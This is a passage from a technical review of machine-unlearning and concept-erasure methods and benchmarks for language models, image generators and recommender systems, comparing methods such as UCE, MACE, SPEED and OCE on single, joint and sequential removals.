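These designs spread quickly. Thaker and colleagues examined 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of work on language-model unlearning, and 82% of them scored their methods on a forget set and a retain set. Almost half used one of five popular benchmarks, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not represent the whole field. Some tests used more than a single batch, such as MUSE, which included a short series of requests.

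### Why researchers kept the tests short

Nobody has retrained versions of large generators to compare edited ones with. Gandikota and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 takes 150,000 GPU-hours, so reference models for ten separate targets would take 1.5 million. A sequence of ten requests would also need ten reference models if the tester scored every step, because the correct model changes with each request. Removing the same ten targets in one batch needs only one reference model. The original training data for language models are also often unavailable, so outsiders could not retrain them even with unlimited computing power.

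TOFU avoids this problem by fine-tuning the model on facts about invented authors. The model knows nothing about these authors beforehand, so a second copy, fine-tuned only on the authors who should stay, can serve as the reference. For the 5% split, this means fine-tuning on 190 authors and 3,800 question-answer pairs, which takes far less compute than training a language model from scratch. The test is less realistic, though, because facts from one short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts repeated across thousands of web pages in a model's training data. The same construction can also be used to test more than one batch, and in FIT, Xu and colleagues use it for a long stream of requests.

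Image researchers also lacked reliable detectors. Gandikota and colleagues used existing software to detect nudity and common objects. The nudity detector raised too many false alarms for one body part, so they checked those images by hand. The object classifier recognised only 15.6% of the unedited model's pictures of a "cassette player", which left little to erase. For artists' styles, they relied on 13 human raters, who gave about 170 ratings each. Real works by a different, similar artist averaged 3.16 out of 5, almost the same as the model's imitations. If people can barely tell an imitation from a similar artist's work, a classifier trained on such styles is unlikely to do much better. Repeating the study after each of ten edits would have taken about 22,000 ratings.

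Kumari and colleagues avoided needing a special detector by using CLIP to label each image with one of two names, such as "Grumpy Cat" or "cat". This works for anything with a name. However, CLIP always assigns one of the two names, even when the image shows neither, so ruined images can be counted as successful erasures.

Testing each extra step also takes more images. For their ten object classes, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 pictures per class with the original model and with each of the ten edited ones, 55,000 in all. Erasing the same classes in sequence and testing after every edit would take the same number. But the results might depend on the order of the edits, unlike those of ten independent erasures. Ten classes can be erased in about 3.6 million orders, and testing five of those would take about 255,000 images.

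Privacy tests require even more computation. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. According to Grimes and colleagues, one of the strongest versions for unlearning trains 256 extra models and runs the unlearning method 10,000 times on each. Auditing a single algorithm therefore takes over 2.5 million runs, without testing a second request. They adapted a weaker attack that needs only one unlearning run, and in their own repeated tests they reported only accuracy.

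Testing a single edit also makes it easier to tell what caused a change. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "garbage truck", the average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 77.4% to 51.5%. The edit was the only change, so it must have caused the drop. If they had then erased "chain saw" from the same model, a low score for chain saws could have come from either edit.

Finally, researchers needed shared tests to compare their methods. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers and found large differences in the models, datasets, data splits and metrics. Only 28 of the papers came with code, and only 12 of those fully explained how to run it. A fixed split such as TOFU's 5% at least lets two teams compare results on the same problem. Once a benchmark is widely used, new papers also tend to adopt it. In the survey by Thaker and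 colleagues, papers that used the five popular benchmarks received about 80% of all citations, so a newcomer who wants to compare results with well-known work has good reason to choose the same test.

### The case for testing one erasure first

These practical reasons support the stronger argument that long tests are premature while single erasures remain unreliable. Every sequence begins with a first request, so a method that fails on one target will not be suitable for a hundred, and a short test can reject it with little effort. Thaker and colleagues similarly want methods to withstand ordinary questions before anyone tries stronger attacks.

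Single erasures were certainly unreliable in 2023. After ESD-u edits, the classifier still recognised the erased class in 12.6% of images on average, and accuracy on the other classes had fallen from 78.2% to 63.2%. Suppose that each further edit does the same proportional damage. After nine edits, the accuracy on a tenth class that nobody has targeted would be

$$78.2\%\times\left(\frac{63.2}{78.2}\right)^{9}\approx 11.5\%$$

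This is slightly below the average for classes the researchers erased on purpose. If a tester then erased the tenth class, the removal would look excellent even if the edit had done nothing. Real damage may not multiply so regularly, but the example shows why a score at the end of a sequence, whether poor or good, can be hard to interpret. The tester would have to measure each class before and after each edit to separate incomplete removal from accumulated damage.

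Testing a single batch is also realistic for some applications. A developer who wants to remove nudity or weapons knowledge before releasing a model can list the targets in advance and make a single edit. WMDP resembles that situation fairly well, but it is a poor model of deletion requests that people make after the release.

### What happened on later requests

The argument for starting with one erasure is sound, but it only justifies using the short test to rule out methods that fail it. The test may be a poor way to choose between the methods that pass, because several experiments suggest that a good result on the first request does not predict good results on later ones.

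Grimes and colleagues deleted 1% of the training data from an image classifier about 40 times in a row, choosing new examples each time. They had tuned every method over 100 trials to preserve accuracy and defeat a simple membership inference attack. One method, BadTeach, soon did no better than random guessing, about 10% accuracy with ten classes. Others kept or improved their accuracy. The experiment was preliminary and used a small network, but all the methods faced the same deletions in the same order, so the difference came from the methods.

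Xu and colleagues found something similar with gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. A single removal did little harm, but the model lost much of its accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set after only 25 requests in sequence. Gradient ascent is the weakest baseline, so this result is weak evidence about unlearning in general.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 celebrities one after another from an image generator. With Concept Ablation, the detector recognised none of the erased celebrities, a perfect score for erasure. But it also recognised none of the 100 celebrities who should have stayed, down from 70.6% before the edits. ESD did badly on both groups, with 23.0% recognition for the erased celebrities and 12.9% for the retained ones. Wu and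 colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, so they may not have found the best settings for the older ones, but settings alone are unlikely to explain a drop from 70.6% to zero.

Related concepts survived when Kumari and colleagues erased four targets jointly in a single edit, but Wu and colleagues erased a hundred targets in a hundred edits, so the two results are not directly comparable. Either the number of targets or the repeated editing could explain the damage Wu and colleagues found. Only comparing joint and sequential erasure of the same targets can separate the two.

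### Problems within a single batch

Other critics have found that the popular benchmarks can mislead even when testing one batch. Thaker and colleagues object that the benchmarks ask about the forget set and the retain set in separate questions, while real questions often mix topics. With separate questions, a method can score well by reacting to the topic, for example by refusing anything about Harry Potter and answering everything else as before.

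They tested this using only ordinary English questions on the benchmark's own subject, without access to the weights or any automated search for weak points. Some questions still brought back supposedly removed information, and the edited model failed others that it should have been able to answer. In one test, they gave general exam questions to a model that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge, replacing one wrong answer in each question with a term common in the unlearning data. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the correct answers were unchanged.

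Thaker and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that define the target through the test questions. WMDP's forget set consists of expert questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while its retain set includes college questions about virology and computer security. If a model gets worse at virology, the benchmark doesn't show whether the method caused damage or correctly removed something that both sets depend on. A developer can also tune a method until it happens to separate the two sets of questions. The WMDP paper warned against relying on the benchmark alone, but Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that did.

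The separation between the forget and retain sets is even harder to defend when requests keep arriving. An artist's style belongs to the retain set until the artist asks for its removal, then moves to the forget set. A method that protects a fixed list of concepts may therefore protect a style through several edits before having to remove it.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) responded to the criticism by building a benchmark called BLUR, which adds mixed questions to four existing tests. The simplest kind joins a question about the target to an unrelated one, such as what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror followed by a question about a kingdom in another fantasy series. BLUR has 400 such pairs for TOFU and 200 for Harry Potter. A second kind puts words from the forget set among the wrong answers, so the options for a question about abstract algebra might include the name of a viral protein.

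The edited models gave much less information about the topic they should have retained when the question about it was paired with another than when it was asked alone. Some methods also made models answer randomly or wrongly when a forbidden keyword appeared. The newer methods were not clearly better than the old ones, and plain gradient ascent often did as well as the newer methods or better. This undermines rankings based on the original tests, because a later method may have improved mainly at distinguishing the two sets of questions.

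BLUR covers only part of the problem, though. Hu and colleagues give the example of a person who asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which can also serve as a bioweapon, so it isn't obvious what a model without weapons knowledge should answer. The paired questions avoid this difficulty because Hu and colleagues deliberately chose retained subjects unrelated to the targets, so each half of a pair clearly concerns one or the other. The questions test whether a model can handle two topics in one prompt, but they are less of a test of how it handles knowledge that is useful for both good and bad purposes.

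Li and colleagues object that most earlier studies of image classifiers removed either a random sample of the training data or a whole class, which they consider the two simplest settings. Their test platform, MUBox, compares 23 methods in six settings, including removing the examples the model had learned best, removing those it had learned worst, and undoing the effect of deliberately corrupted data. No method, not even winners of an unlearning competition, was consistently effective across the settings. But all six settings involve deleting one set of data from one trained model, so MUBox doesn't test repeated requests.

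For language models, Xu and colleagues point out that each of the main benchmarks covers only one kind of content. TOFU and RWKU (a benchmark about real celebrities) cover personal information, MUSE covers copyright, and WMDP covers harmful knowledge. A method could therefore specialise in one kind of deletion without anyone noticing, while a deployed model would receive requests for every kind. Xu and colleagues add that earlier experiments with sequential requests typically stopped before the tenth. That is far fewer than the thousands of removal requests Google receives each week for its search results, even if only a small fraction of those would ever apply to a model.

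### Deletions that are too large

In recommender systems, which suggest products or songs from people's past behaviour, *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for deleting too much at once. Those benchmarks removed up to 5% of the data in one request. On MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings, 5% would be a million ratings. TOFU's largest split similarly removes a tenth of the invented authors at once.

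Lubitzsch and colleagues interviewed senior staff at European companies whose recommender systems serve millions of users. Deletion requests take effect only when these companies next retrain their models, usually every week or month. Unlearning would be useful mainly between retrainings, for small requests that shouldn't have to wait. Regular retraining also limits how long a sequence of unlearning edits can become and discards any damage the edits have done. The developer of a large image generator can't afford to retrain every month, so the edits and any damage from them stay in the model.

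ERASE therefore uses small, repeated deletions. In one scenario, people ask the system to forget sensitive purchases, such as alcohol bought by someone with an addiction. Each request covers one person, and all the requests together make up 0.01% of the data, or about 2,000 ratings in a dataset the size of MovieLens. The other scenario removes fake activity by spammers, who need many interactions to influence the recommendations. Its requests are larger, each covering 256 spam accounts, and the fake data makes up 1% of the training set.

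Recommender models are small enough to retrain, so ERASE can compare edited models with retrained ones. Lubitzsch and colleagues released 150 retrained models, and the whole project took just over 13,000 GPU-hours, about 9% of the figure for Stable Diffusion 2.0. In most experiments, at least one unlearning method matched retraining, but no method did so in every experiment. General-purpose methods often got worse as requests accumulated, especially in models based on attention or recurrence. SCIF, a method designed for recommender systems, was the most consistent. After spam was removed from a shopping dataset, the model edited with SCIF had a ranking quality within 0.02% of the retrained model's, while the one edited with Seif, a general-purpose method, lost almost all of its ranking quality.

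Even when requests were small, every method that ran to completion on Instacart grocery data left more people with sensitive recommendations than retraining did. The gap was 23 percentage points for the best method and 45 for SCIF. These averages don't show whether the methods failed on the first request or got worse over the sequence.

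## Erasing many concepts at once

Kumari and colleagues tested joint erasure on only four targets at a time. UCE and MACE extended joint erasure to much longer lists of targets, and researchers still compare new methods with these two.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes UCE as a combination of two older methods, TIME and MEMIT. TIME edits the cross-attention layers of an image generator, and MEMIT computes weight changes in closed form to alter facts in a language model. UCE adds an explicit list of concepts to preserve, so the edit is a compromise between erasing the target concepts and preserving the listed ones.

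### The least-squares edit

Let $W$ be a key or value matrix in a cross-attention layer. The columns of $C_1$ are the embeddings of the targets, those of $C_*$ are their anchors, and those of $C_0$ are the retained concepts. UCE looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)C_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta C_0\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The first term redirects the targets to their anchors, and the second protects the retained concepts. The third keeps the whole change small, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out that it also guarantees that the solution exists. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives

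$$\left[\Delta C_1-W(C_*-C_1)\right]C_1^T+\Delta C_0C_0^T+\lambda\Delta=0$$

and therefore

$$\Delta=W(C_*-C_1)\,C_1^T\left(C_1C_1^T+C_0C_0^T+\lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

Each row of $W$ has its own least-squares problem, so one row is enough to show how the edit behaves. For example, the row $(1,0)$ maps a prompt with embedding $(a,b)$ to the output $a$. The target concept, with embedding $(1,0)$, has output 1, and its anchor has output 0. A neighbouring concept with embedding $(0.8,0.6)$ has output 0.8, which the edit should preserve.

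With $\lambda=0$ and only the neighbour protected, the change must exactly satisfy $\Delta_1=-1$ and $0.8\Delta_1+0.6\Delta_2=0$. The only solution is $(-1,\,1.33)$. This also moves the output for an unlisted prompt at $(0,1)$ from 0 to 1.33, a larger change than the target's.

If the developer protects that prompt too, with equal weight on all three errors, no change satisfies every condition. The formula gives $(-0.68,\,0.24)$.

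| Prompt | Before | Wanted | Neighbour protected | Neighbour and third prompt protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Neighbour $(0.8,0.6)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Third prompt $(0,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.24 |

The erasure is now incomplete and the neighbour has lost half its output. A heavier weight on the target would erase more of it but damage the other two more. The damage also grows as the protected neighbour becomes more similar to the target. If the two are separated by an angle $\phi$, an exact edit moves the third prompt by $\cot\phi$, which is 1.33 in the example but 5.7 at 10 degrees.

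Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a short list of concepts constrains the edit in only a small share of them. Related names also lie close together, so preserving some can help protect others. When Gandikota and colleagues set UCE to preserve some artists while removing others, the edit did much less damage to artists on neither list.

### Modules, protected directions and rotations

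MACE combines a closed-form edit with training to decide what should replace a target. *ACE* (2025) describes the edit as minimising the attention left on the target. MACE then trains a LoRA module for each target. A segmentation model marks where the target appears in sample images, and training lowers the attention between the target's token and that region.

The remaining step fuses the modules into one matrix $W^*$. With $e_t$ for the embedding of a target, $A_tB_t$ for its module and $e_g$ for the embedding of a general concept, the fusion minimises

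$$\sum_t\lVert W^*e_t-(W+A_tB_t)e_t\rVert^2+\sum_g\lVert W^*e_g-We_g\rVert^2$$

This is the same problem UCE solves, except that it uses the module's output instead of the anchor's. Each module has learned a replacement from images, so the fusion starts from better values, but the edits for different targets still conflict because they change the same matrix. The training also limits MACE to diffusion models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* classes MACE as inapplicable to autoregressive image generators, which have no denoising schedule.

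RECE (Gong and colleagues, 2024) also builds on UCE. After an edit, it calculates embeddings that would still produce the target concept and erases those too. This makes the removal harder to evade but adds more conditions to the same least-squares problem.

The compromise between the two lists is what Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, set out to avoid. In UCE, they argue, the error on retained concepts stays above zero and accumulates as targets are added. SPEED allows only changes that have no effect on the retained concepts. These changes form the null space of $C_0$, the set of row vectors $v$ with $vC_0=0$. If $P$ is the projection onto this space, then $\Delta PC_0=0$ for any $\Delta$, and the method needs to minimise only

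$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)C_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2$$

In the two-number example, protecting the neighbour leaves a one-dimensional null space, the line through $(0.6,-0.8)$. The exact change $(-1,1.33)$ lies on this line. Protecting the third prompt as well leaves only the zero vector, so SPEED could not make any edit. In general, with embeddings of length $d$ and $r$ independent retained concepts, $d-r$ directions remain, so a long retain list uses them up. AlphaEdit, an earlier null-space method for language models, also uses directions in which retained concepts vary only slightly. This leaves more directions for editing but makes the protection inexact.

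SPEED shortens the list instead. It calculates how far an unprotected erasure would shift each retained concept and drops those with a below-average shift. It then adds slightly altered versions of the remaining concepts and holds the outputs constant for the empty prompt and for the token that starts every prompt. Li and colleagues tested these additions by erasing Van Gogh and measuring the FID between pictures in four other painters' styles before and after the edit. The average FID was 50.4 with the plain null-space edit. It fell to 48.2 after they fixed the two constant inputs, to 38.0 after they also shortened the list, and to 29.4 after they also added the altered versions. Choosing what to protect therefore mattered more than the projection alone.

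Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, object to adding any $\Delta$ to the weights. They changed the key and value matrices in three ways and looked at the resulting pictures of a cat. Halving every weight made almost no difference. A small rotation shared by a whole layer changed what the picture showed, and independent rotations of single neurons ruined the image. They concluded that a neuron's direction carries the meaning, while the angles between neurons carry the model's general ability. One concept is thin evidence for so broad a claim, but it motivates a distinct kind of edit, a multiplication by an orthogonal matrix $P$:

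$$\min_{P^TP=I}\ \lVert PWC_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert PWC_0-WC_0\rVert^2$$

This is a classical problem with a direct solution. Put $A=[WC_1,WC_0]$ and $B=[WC_*,WC_0]$, decompose $BA^T$ into $U\Sigma V^T$, and take $P=UV^T$.

An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot shrink the target's output to zero as in the example above. It also preserves the angle between the outputs for "Snoopy" and "dog", so "Snoopy" can take the old output of "dog" only if the output for "dog" moves as well. With many targets, these required moves conflict. Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) therefore drops the one-to-one matching and turns the space spanned by all the targets towards the space spanned by all the anchors. In a test with 100 targets, this change cut recognition of the erased people from 7.6% to 3.4% and raised recognition of the retained ones from 91.4% to 94.4%. However, a target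 may end up between several anchors, which makes OCE less suitable for precise replacements.

### The test with 100 celebrities

The usual test of joint erasure comes from the MACE paper. The tester removes 10, 50 or 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in one edit and uses another 100 celebrities to measure retention. The edited model generates 500 images of the targets and 500 of the retained celebrities from five prompt templates, and the GIPHY Celebrity Detector identifies the face in each image. With 100 targets, each celebrity appears in only five images.

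Li and colleagues ran the test in 2025, and Sun and colleagues ran it in 2026. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of target images in which the detector still recognised the celebrity. The second is the corresponding percentage for retained celebrities.

| Method | 2025, 10 targets | 2025, 50 | 2025, 100 | 2026, 10 targets | 2026, 50 | 2026, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.0 / 89.7 | 93.1 / 89.7 | 90.2 / 89.7 | 94.4 / 97.5 | 97.1 / 97.5 | 99.2 / 97.5 |
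| UCE | 0.2 / 71.2 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 20.9 | 2.5 / 90.9 | 38.9 / 88.3 | 58.7 / 76.8 |
| RECE | 0.3 / 67.4 | 1.0 / 19.8 | 2.4 / 23.7 | 0.3 / 80.0 | 0.0 / 36.2 | 0.0 / 21.8 |
| MACE | 1.6 / 87.7 | 3.4 / 84.3 | 4.8 / 80.2 | 1.9 / 96.7 | 3.8 / 93.2 | 8.0 / 91.6 |
| SPEED | 1.8 / 89.1 | 3.5 / 88.5 | 5.9 / 85.5 | 3.2 / 96.5 | 4.0 / 95.1 | 5.2 / 92.7 |
| OCE | – | – | – | 0.6 / 96.9 | 2.7 / 95.9 | 3.4 / 94.4 |

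UCE breaks down between 10 and 50 targets in both the 2025 and 2026 runs, but in opposite ways. In the 2025 run it erased every target, along with most of the celebrities it was meant to retain. Its CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5, which means the images had largely stopped matching the captions, so the perfect erasure score is mostly a result of general damage to the model. In the 2026 run the CLIP score was still 25.2, but more than half of the images of people it was meant to erase remained recognisable. Different weights on the two terms of UCE's least-squares problem, or different retain lists, could explain the difference, since these settings can favour either erasure or retention. The published figures for UCE at this scale are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform with carefully chosen settings.

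RECE's results agree much better. It erases nearly everyone targeted, but retention drops steeply by 50 targets, as expected from a method that adds conditions to UCE's.

MACE, SPEED and OCE decline gradually. From 10 to 100 targets, MACE's retention fell by 7.5 points in 2025 and 5.1 in 2026, and SPEED's fell by 3.6 and 3.9. SPEED's advantage over MACE on retention with 100 targets is fairly credible, because it also appears in the run by Sun and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method. OCE's lead over SPEED is less certain, because the gap in erasure is 1.8 percentage points, or nine images out of 500, which could be due to chance.

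The difference in speed is much clearer. For 100 targets, MACE takes about half an hour, SPEED 5 seconds and OCE 4.3 seconds. Sun and colleagues note that SPEED's figure leaves out the time needed to prepare its retain list. OCE also gathers statistics from general captions beforehand, but this takes only three seconds and a developer can reuse the result.

The older fine-tuning methods do badly even without repeated edits. In the 2026 run, erasing 100 celebrities at once with Concept Ablation left only 11.1% of retained celebrities recognisable, and ESD left 24.2%. Erasing many concepts at once can therefore cause much of the damage that Wu and colleagues saw after 100 separate edits. But Li and colleagues measured 58.8% for Concept Ablation, with much weaker erasure, so the results for this method also depend heavily on who runs the test.

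### Damage to similar concepts

Celebrities may be unusually easy to separate because they have distinctive names and share an obvious anchor, "person". A good result on them does not carry over to other kinds of targets, and MACE is the clearest example.

Li and colleagues erased Snoopy alone, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, starting from the original model each time. They used FID to compare pictures of Pikachu from before and after each edit, where a higher number means a greater change.

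| Method | 1 character erased | 2 erased | 3 erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 65.7 | 91.7 | 110.1 |
| UCE | 19.1 | 23.5 | 29.2 |
| SPEED | 16.8 | 22.5 | 21.4 |

Erasing three cartoon characters with MACE severely altered a fourth, although the method coped with erasing 100 celebrities. Hello Kitty showed the same pattern. UCE did far less damage than MACE here, whereas it did more damage in the 2025 celebrity test. Part of the difference comes from how much each method removes. MACE lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.5 to 20.9, while SPEED lowered it only to 23.5. Li and colleagues consider any removal beyond successful erasure excessive, but a rights-holder who wants no trace of a character might prefer the lower score.

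SPEED's strict protection may also weaken its erasure. Sun and colleagues removed single object classes and then asked for pictures of them. After SPEED's edit, CLIP still recognised an aeroplane in 57.8% of images and a bird in 38.5%, compared with 9.1% and 9.9% for MACE. If a target resembles something on the retain list, few permitted directions can remove it.

*Erasing More Than Intended?*, the paper behind the EraseBench benchmark, studies this kind of spillover, in which erasure degrades the generation of concepts nobody asked to remove. Retention scores from a fixed list of distant concepts can miss it.

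### Grouping related targets

The damage can also extend to the category the targets belong to. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing a "person" as more celebrities are erased. The standard celebrity test would not reveal this, because all its retained prompts include a specific person's name.

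Their method first asks a language model to sort the targets under broader concepts, which they call supertypes. The macaw and the bald eagle go under "bird", for instance, and actors under "person". Each group then shares one LoRA module, where MACE would train one per target. The module adds $AB$ to the weight matrix $W$. Before training, the developer chooses $B$ so that it gives zero for the embedding $e_p$ of the supertype, and then trains only $A$. Whatever values $A$ takes,

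$$(W+AB)\,e_p=We_p$$

so the module cannot change the output for "bird". This is SPEED's idea applied to an adapter. The guarantee covers each module separately and only as far as $B$ captures the supertype's descriptions. The final step fuses the modules with MACE's objective, which preserves general concepts only approximately.

The test erases 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four pornographic concepts together. It measures retention on another 100 celebrities and 100 objects.

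| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Erased objects recognised | Nudity detections | Retained celebrities | Retained objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.0% | 1.3% | 59 | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 163 | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 158 | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| Concept hierarchy | 7.5% | 4.2% | 121 | 83.4% | 65.0% |

The methods differ more on objects than on celebrities, which again suggests that celebrities are the easier case. The 65.0% for retained objects may be slightly high, since the same configuration scores 61.5% in the paper's ablation, but both figures are well above MACE's.

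The hierarchy contributes less to these scores than the paper's title implies. When Tu and colleagues went back to one module per target but kept the protected $B$, average retention barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.5%, while the modules grew from 7.1 to 28.5 megabytes. When they also removed the protection, retention fell to 67.8%. Grouping mainly saves storage, and the restriction on $B$ is mostly responsible for preserving other concepts. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that targets with little in common would gain less from either.

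### Many erasable concepts, or many in one prompt

*DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) distinguishes between erasure scope and erasure subset. The scope is the number of concepts the system is ready to remove, and the subset is the number it has to remove from a particular image. The celebrity test has a scope of up to 100 and a subset of one, because each prompt names one person.

DyME keeps a LoRA adapter for each concept in the scope and switches on only those that a prompt calls for. If several are active, it averages their noise predictions. Adapters for similar concepts tend to push the cross-attention output in the same direction and interfere with each other. If $\Delta O_i$ is the change in output that adapter $i$ causes, training therefore reduces

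$$\frac{\langle\Delta O_i,\Delta O_j\rangle}{\lVert\Delta O_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta O_j\rVert}$$

for pairs of adapters. A further penalty on the adapters' weights aims to keep them apart on prompts that did not occur in training.

Liu and colleagues erased 5, 10, 15 and 20 everyday classes, such as beaver, otter and whale, and checked how well 50 other classes were retained. MACE's retention fell from 78.3% with five targets to 14.7% with twenty, and ESD's from 67.1% to 5.2%. SPM, another adapter method, retained between 84.9% and 90.1% but had trouble erasing. With twenty targets, its model still drew a recognisable otter in 67.5% of images, up from 15.0% with five.

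DyME retained 90.5% at every scope, the same score as the unedited model, because a prompt without a target activates no adapter. The test prompts also named their targets, so DyME could easily tell which adapters to use. A description or a misspelling would make that choice harder. Anyone who has the model files can also run the model without the adapters.

The subset test is more demanding for DyME because it has to combine several adapters. The prompts name two to five classes, as in "a photo of the beaver, dolphin, and otter". An image counts as a failed erasure if any target appears, and as successful retention only if CLIP ranks all the requested non-targets at the top. The competing methods had a scope of just five in this test. The cells again give the percentages for targets and for retained concepts.

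| Method | 2 in prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.5 / 70.5 | 99.5 / 64.0 | 100 / 37.5 | 100 / 25.5 |
| MACE | 12.0 / 27.5 | 17.0 / 20.5 | 17.5 / 15.5 | 14.5 / 11.5 |
| SPM | 32.5 / 60.5 | 36.0 / 33.0 | 60.0 / 21.5 | 53.0 / 22.0 |
| DyME without the penalties | 40.0 / 70.5 | 47.0 / 64.0 | 67.0 / 37.5 | 58.5 / 25.5 |
| DyME | 2.0 / 70.5 | 4.0 / 64.0 | 7.0 / 37.5 | 6.0 / 25.5 |

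When a prompt contains five targets, the penalties cut the targets' appearance rate from 58.5% to 6.0%. Retention falls because Stable Diffusion itself seldom draws all five things a prompt requests.

A single word can also stand for many targets. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark ErasureBench-H for this case. It arranges 300 characters into 73 series and 27 brands, so a request to erase "Disney" covers everyone from Mickey Mouse to Simba. The largest group has 62 characters. DyME left the target visible in 7.5% of images for single characters, 17.5% for large series and 51.0% for large brands, compared with 92.0% for the unedited model. MACE left only 4.5% for large brands, but kept almost nothing else. Retention for large brands is a weak measure of either method, because even the unedited model passed only 7.5% of the time. But DyME's averaging of many adapters clearly reaches a limit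 on erasure.

Another way to keep removals from interfering is to confine each one to its own part of the picture. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, leave the weights alone and intervene during generation. The developer supplies keywords and example images for specific kinds of harmful content, each with a safe alternative, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". At every denoising step, the method compares the direction in which the prompt pushes the image with the direction of the harmful concept. Once the two are similar enough, it finds the affected regions and corrects the noise prediction:

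$$\tilde\epsilon'=\tilde\epsilon+\sum_f s_f\,M_f\odot\left(d_f^{\text{safe}}-d_f^{\text{harm}}\right)$$

Here $d_f^{\text{safe}}$ and $d_f^{\text{harm}}$ are the directions for one kind of content $f$, $s_f$ is the strength, and the mask $M_f$ limits the correction to certain locations. Each location belongs to at most one mask, so corrections for different concepts never add up at the same location.

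Kil and colleagues compared removing seven broad concepts (sexual content, violence, self-harm, shocking content, illegal activity, harassment and hate) separately with removing them all together. They used 60 prompts per concept and had a vision-language model grade the images. An image passed if it was safe or only partly problematic, and failed if it was unrelated to the prompt, so that noise would not count as a successful erasure. The model's grades matched those of human raters on 82.6% of images overall, but on only 70.0% for harassment.

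The average pass rate was 73.6% with separate removal and 73.1% with joint removal. SAFREE, which removes harmful directions from the prompt's embedding, fell from 54.5% to 41.9%, largely because more of its images were unrelated to the prompt. UCE scored 33.8% with separate removal and 35.2% with joint removal, about the same as the unedited model's 35.0%, so the keyword edits that work on celebrities' names had almost no effect on these looser categories.

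The average pass rate for spatial guidance held steady, but the rates for individual categories changed in both directions. Joint removal lowered the pass rate for sexual content from 98.3% to 88.3% and raised the one for illegal activity from 46.7% to 65.0%. Kil and colleagues suggest that guidance against one concept can also help remove a related one, as when the guidance against self-harm catches something in a violent scene. SAFREE's losses were concentrated in a few categories. Its pass rate for shocking content dropped from 81.7% to 25.0%, while its rate for sexual content, the category researchers most often use to test such safeguards, stayed at about 85%.

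## Erasing image concepts one after another

According to Wu and colleagues, Heng and Soh's Selective Amnesia (2023) was the first method to treat forgetting in an image generator as a continual-learning problem. In continual learning, a model learns new tasks one at a time, and the main problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from earlier ones. Sequential erasure has the same problem because a later edit can undo an earlier one. Lee and colleagues expect more interference here than in ordinary continual learning because the model has already learned both the concepts it must lose and those it must keep.

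### Six styles in a row

In 2024, UnlearnCanvas, the test bed of photographs redrawn in artificial styles, included a test of erasing concepts one after another as well as singly. According to *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), no method handled the successive requests well. Retention got worse as requests accumulated, erased styles returned, and some models failed catastrophically on concepts they should have kept.

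The methods had looked very different on single requests. Each cell in the table below gives unlearning accuracy, retention in the target's own domain and retention in the other domain, in per cent. Every request starts from a fresh copy of the model.

| Method | One style erased | One object erased |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 / 96.0 / 92.7 | 46.7 / 90.1 / 82.0 |
| UCE | 98.4 / 60.2 / 47.7 | 94.3 / 39.4 / 34.7 |
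| ESD | 98.6 / 81.0 / 94.0 | 92.2 / 55.8 / 44.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 / 90.4 / 95.1 | 86.9 / 96.4 / 99.6 |
| Mutual information | 80.1 / 94.0 / 93.2 | 81.1 / 91.4 / 96.7 |

SalUn (saliency unlearning) has the best average. It redirects the target to an anchor and trains on pictures of retained concepts to repair the damage. Cheng and colleagues object that this repair doesn't reach far beyond the concepts in those pictures. On ordinary captions, FID worsened from 37.3 for the test bed's unedited model to 49.7 for the model edited with SalUn.

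Their own method, the last row of the table, uses no retained pictures. The aim is an edited model whose images $x$ a perfect classifier would never assign to the target $c$, so that $p(c\mid x)$ approaches zero. By Bayes' rule, this probability equals $p(x\mid c)\,p(c)/p(x)$. Since $p(c)$ is constant, only the ratio $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$ matters. Its logarithm measures how much information the target's name and the image share, and the original diffusion model can estimate it by comparing its noise predictions with and without the name. After several simplifications, the loss is

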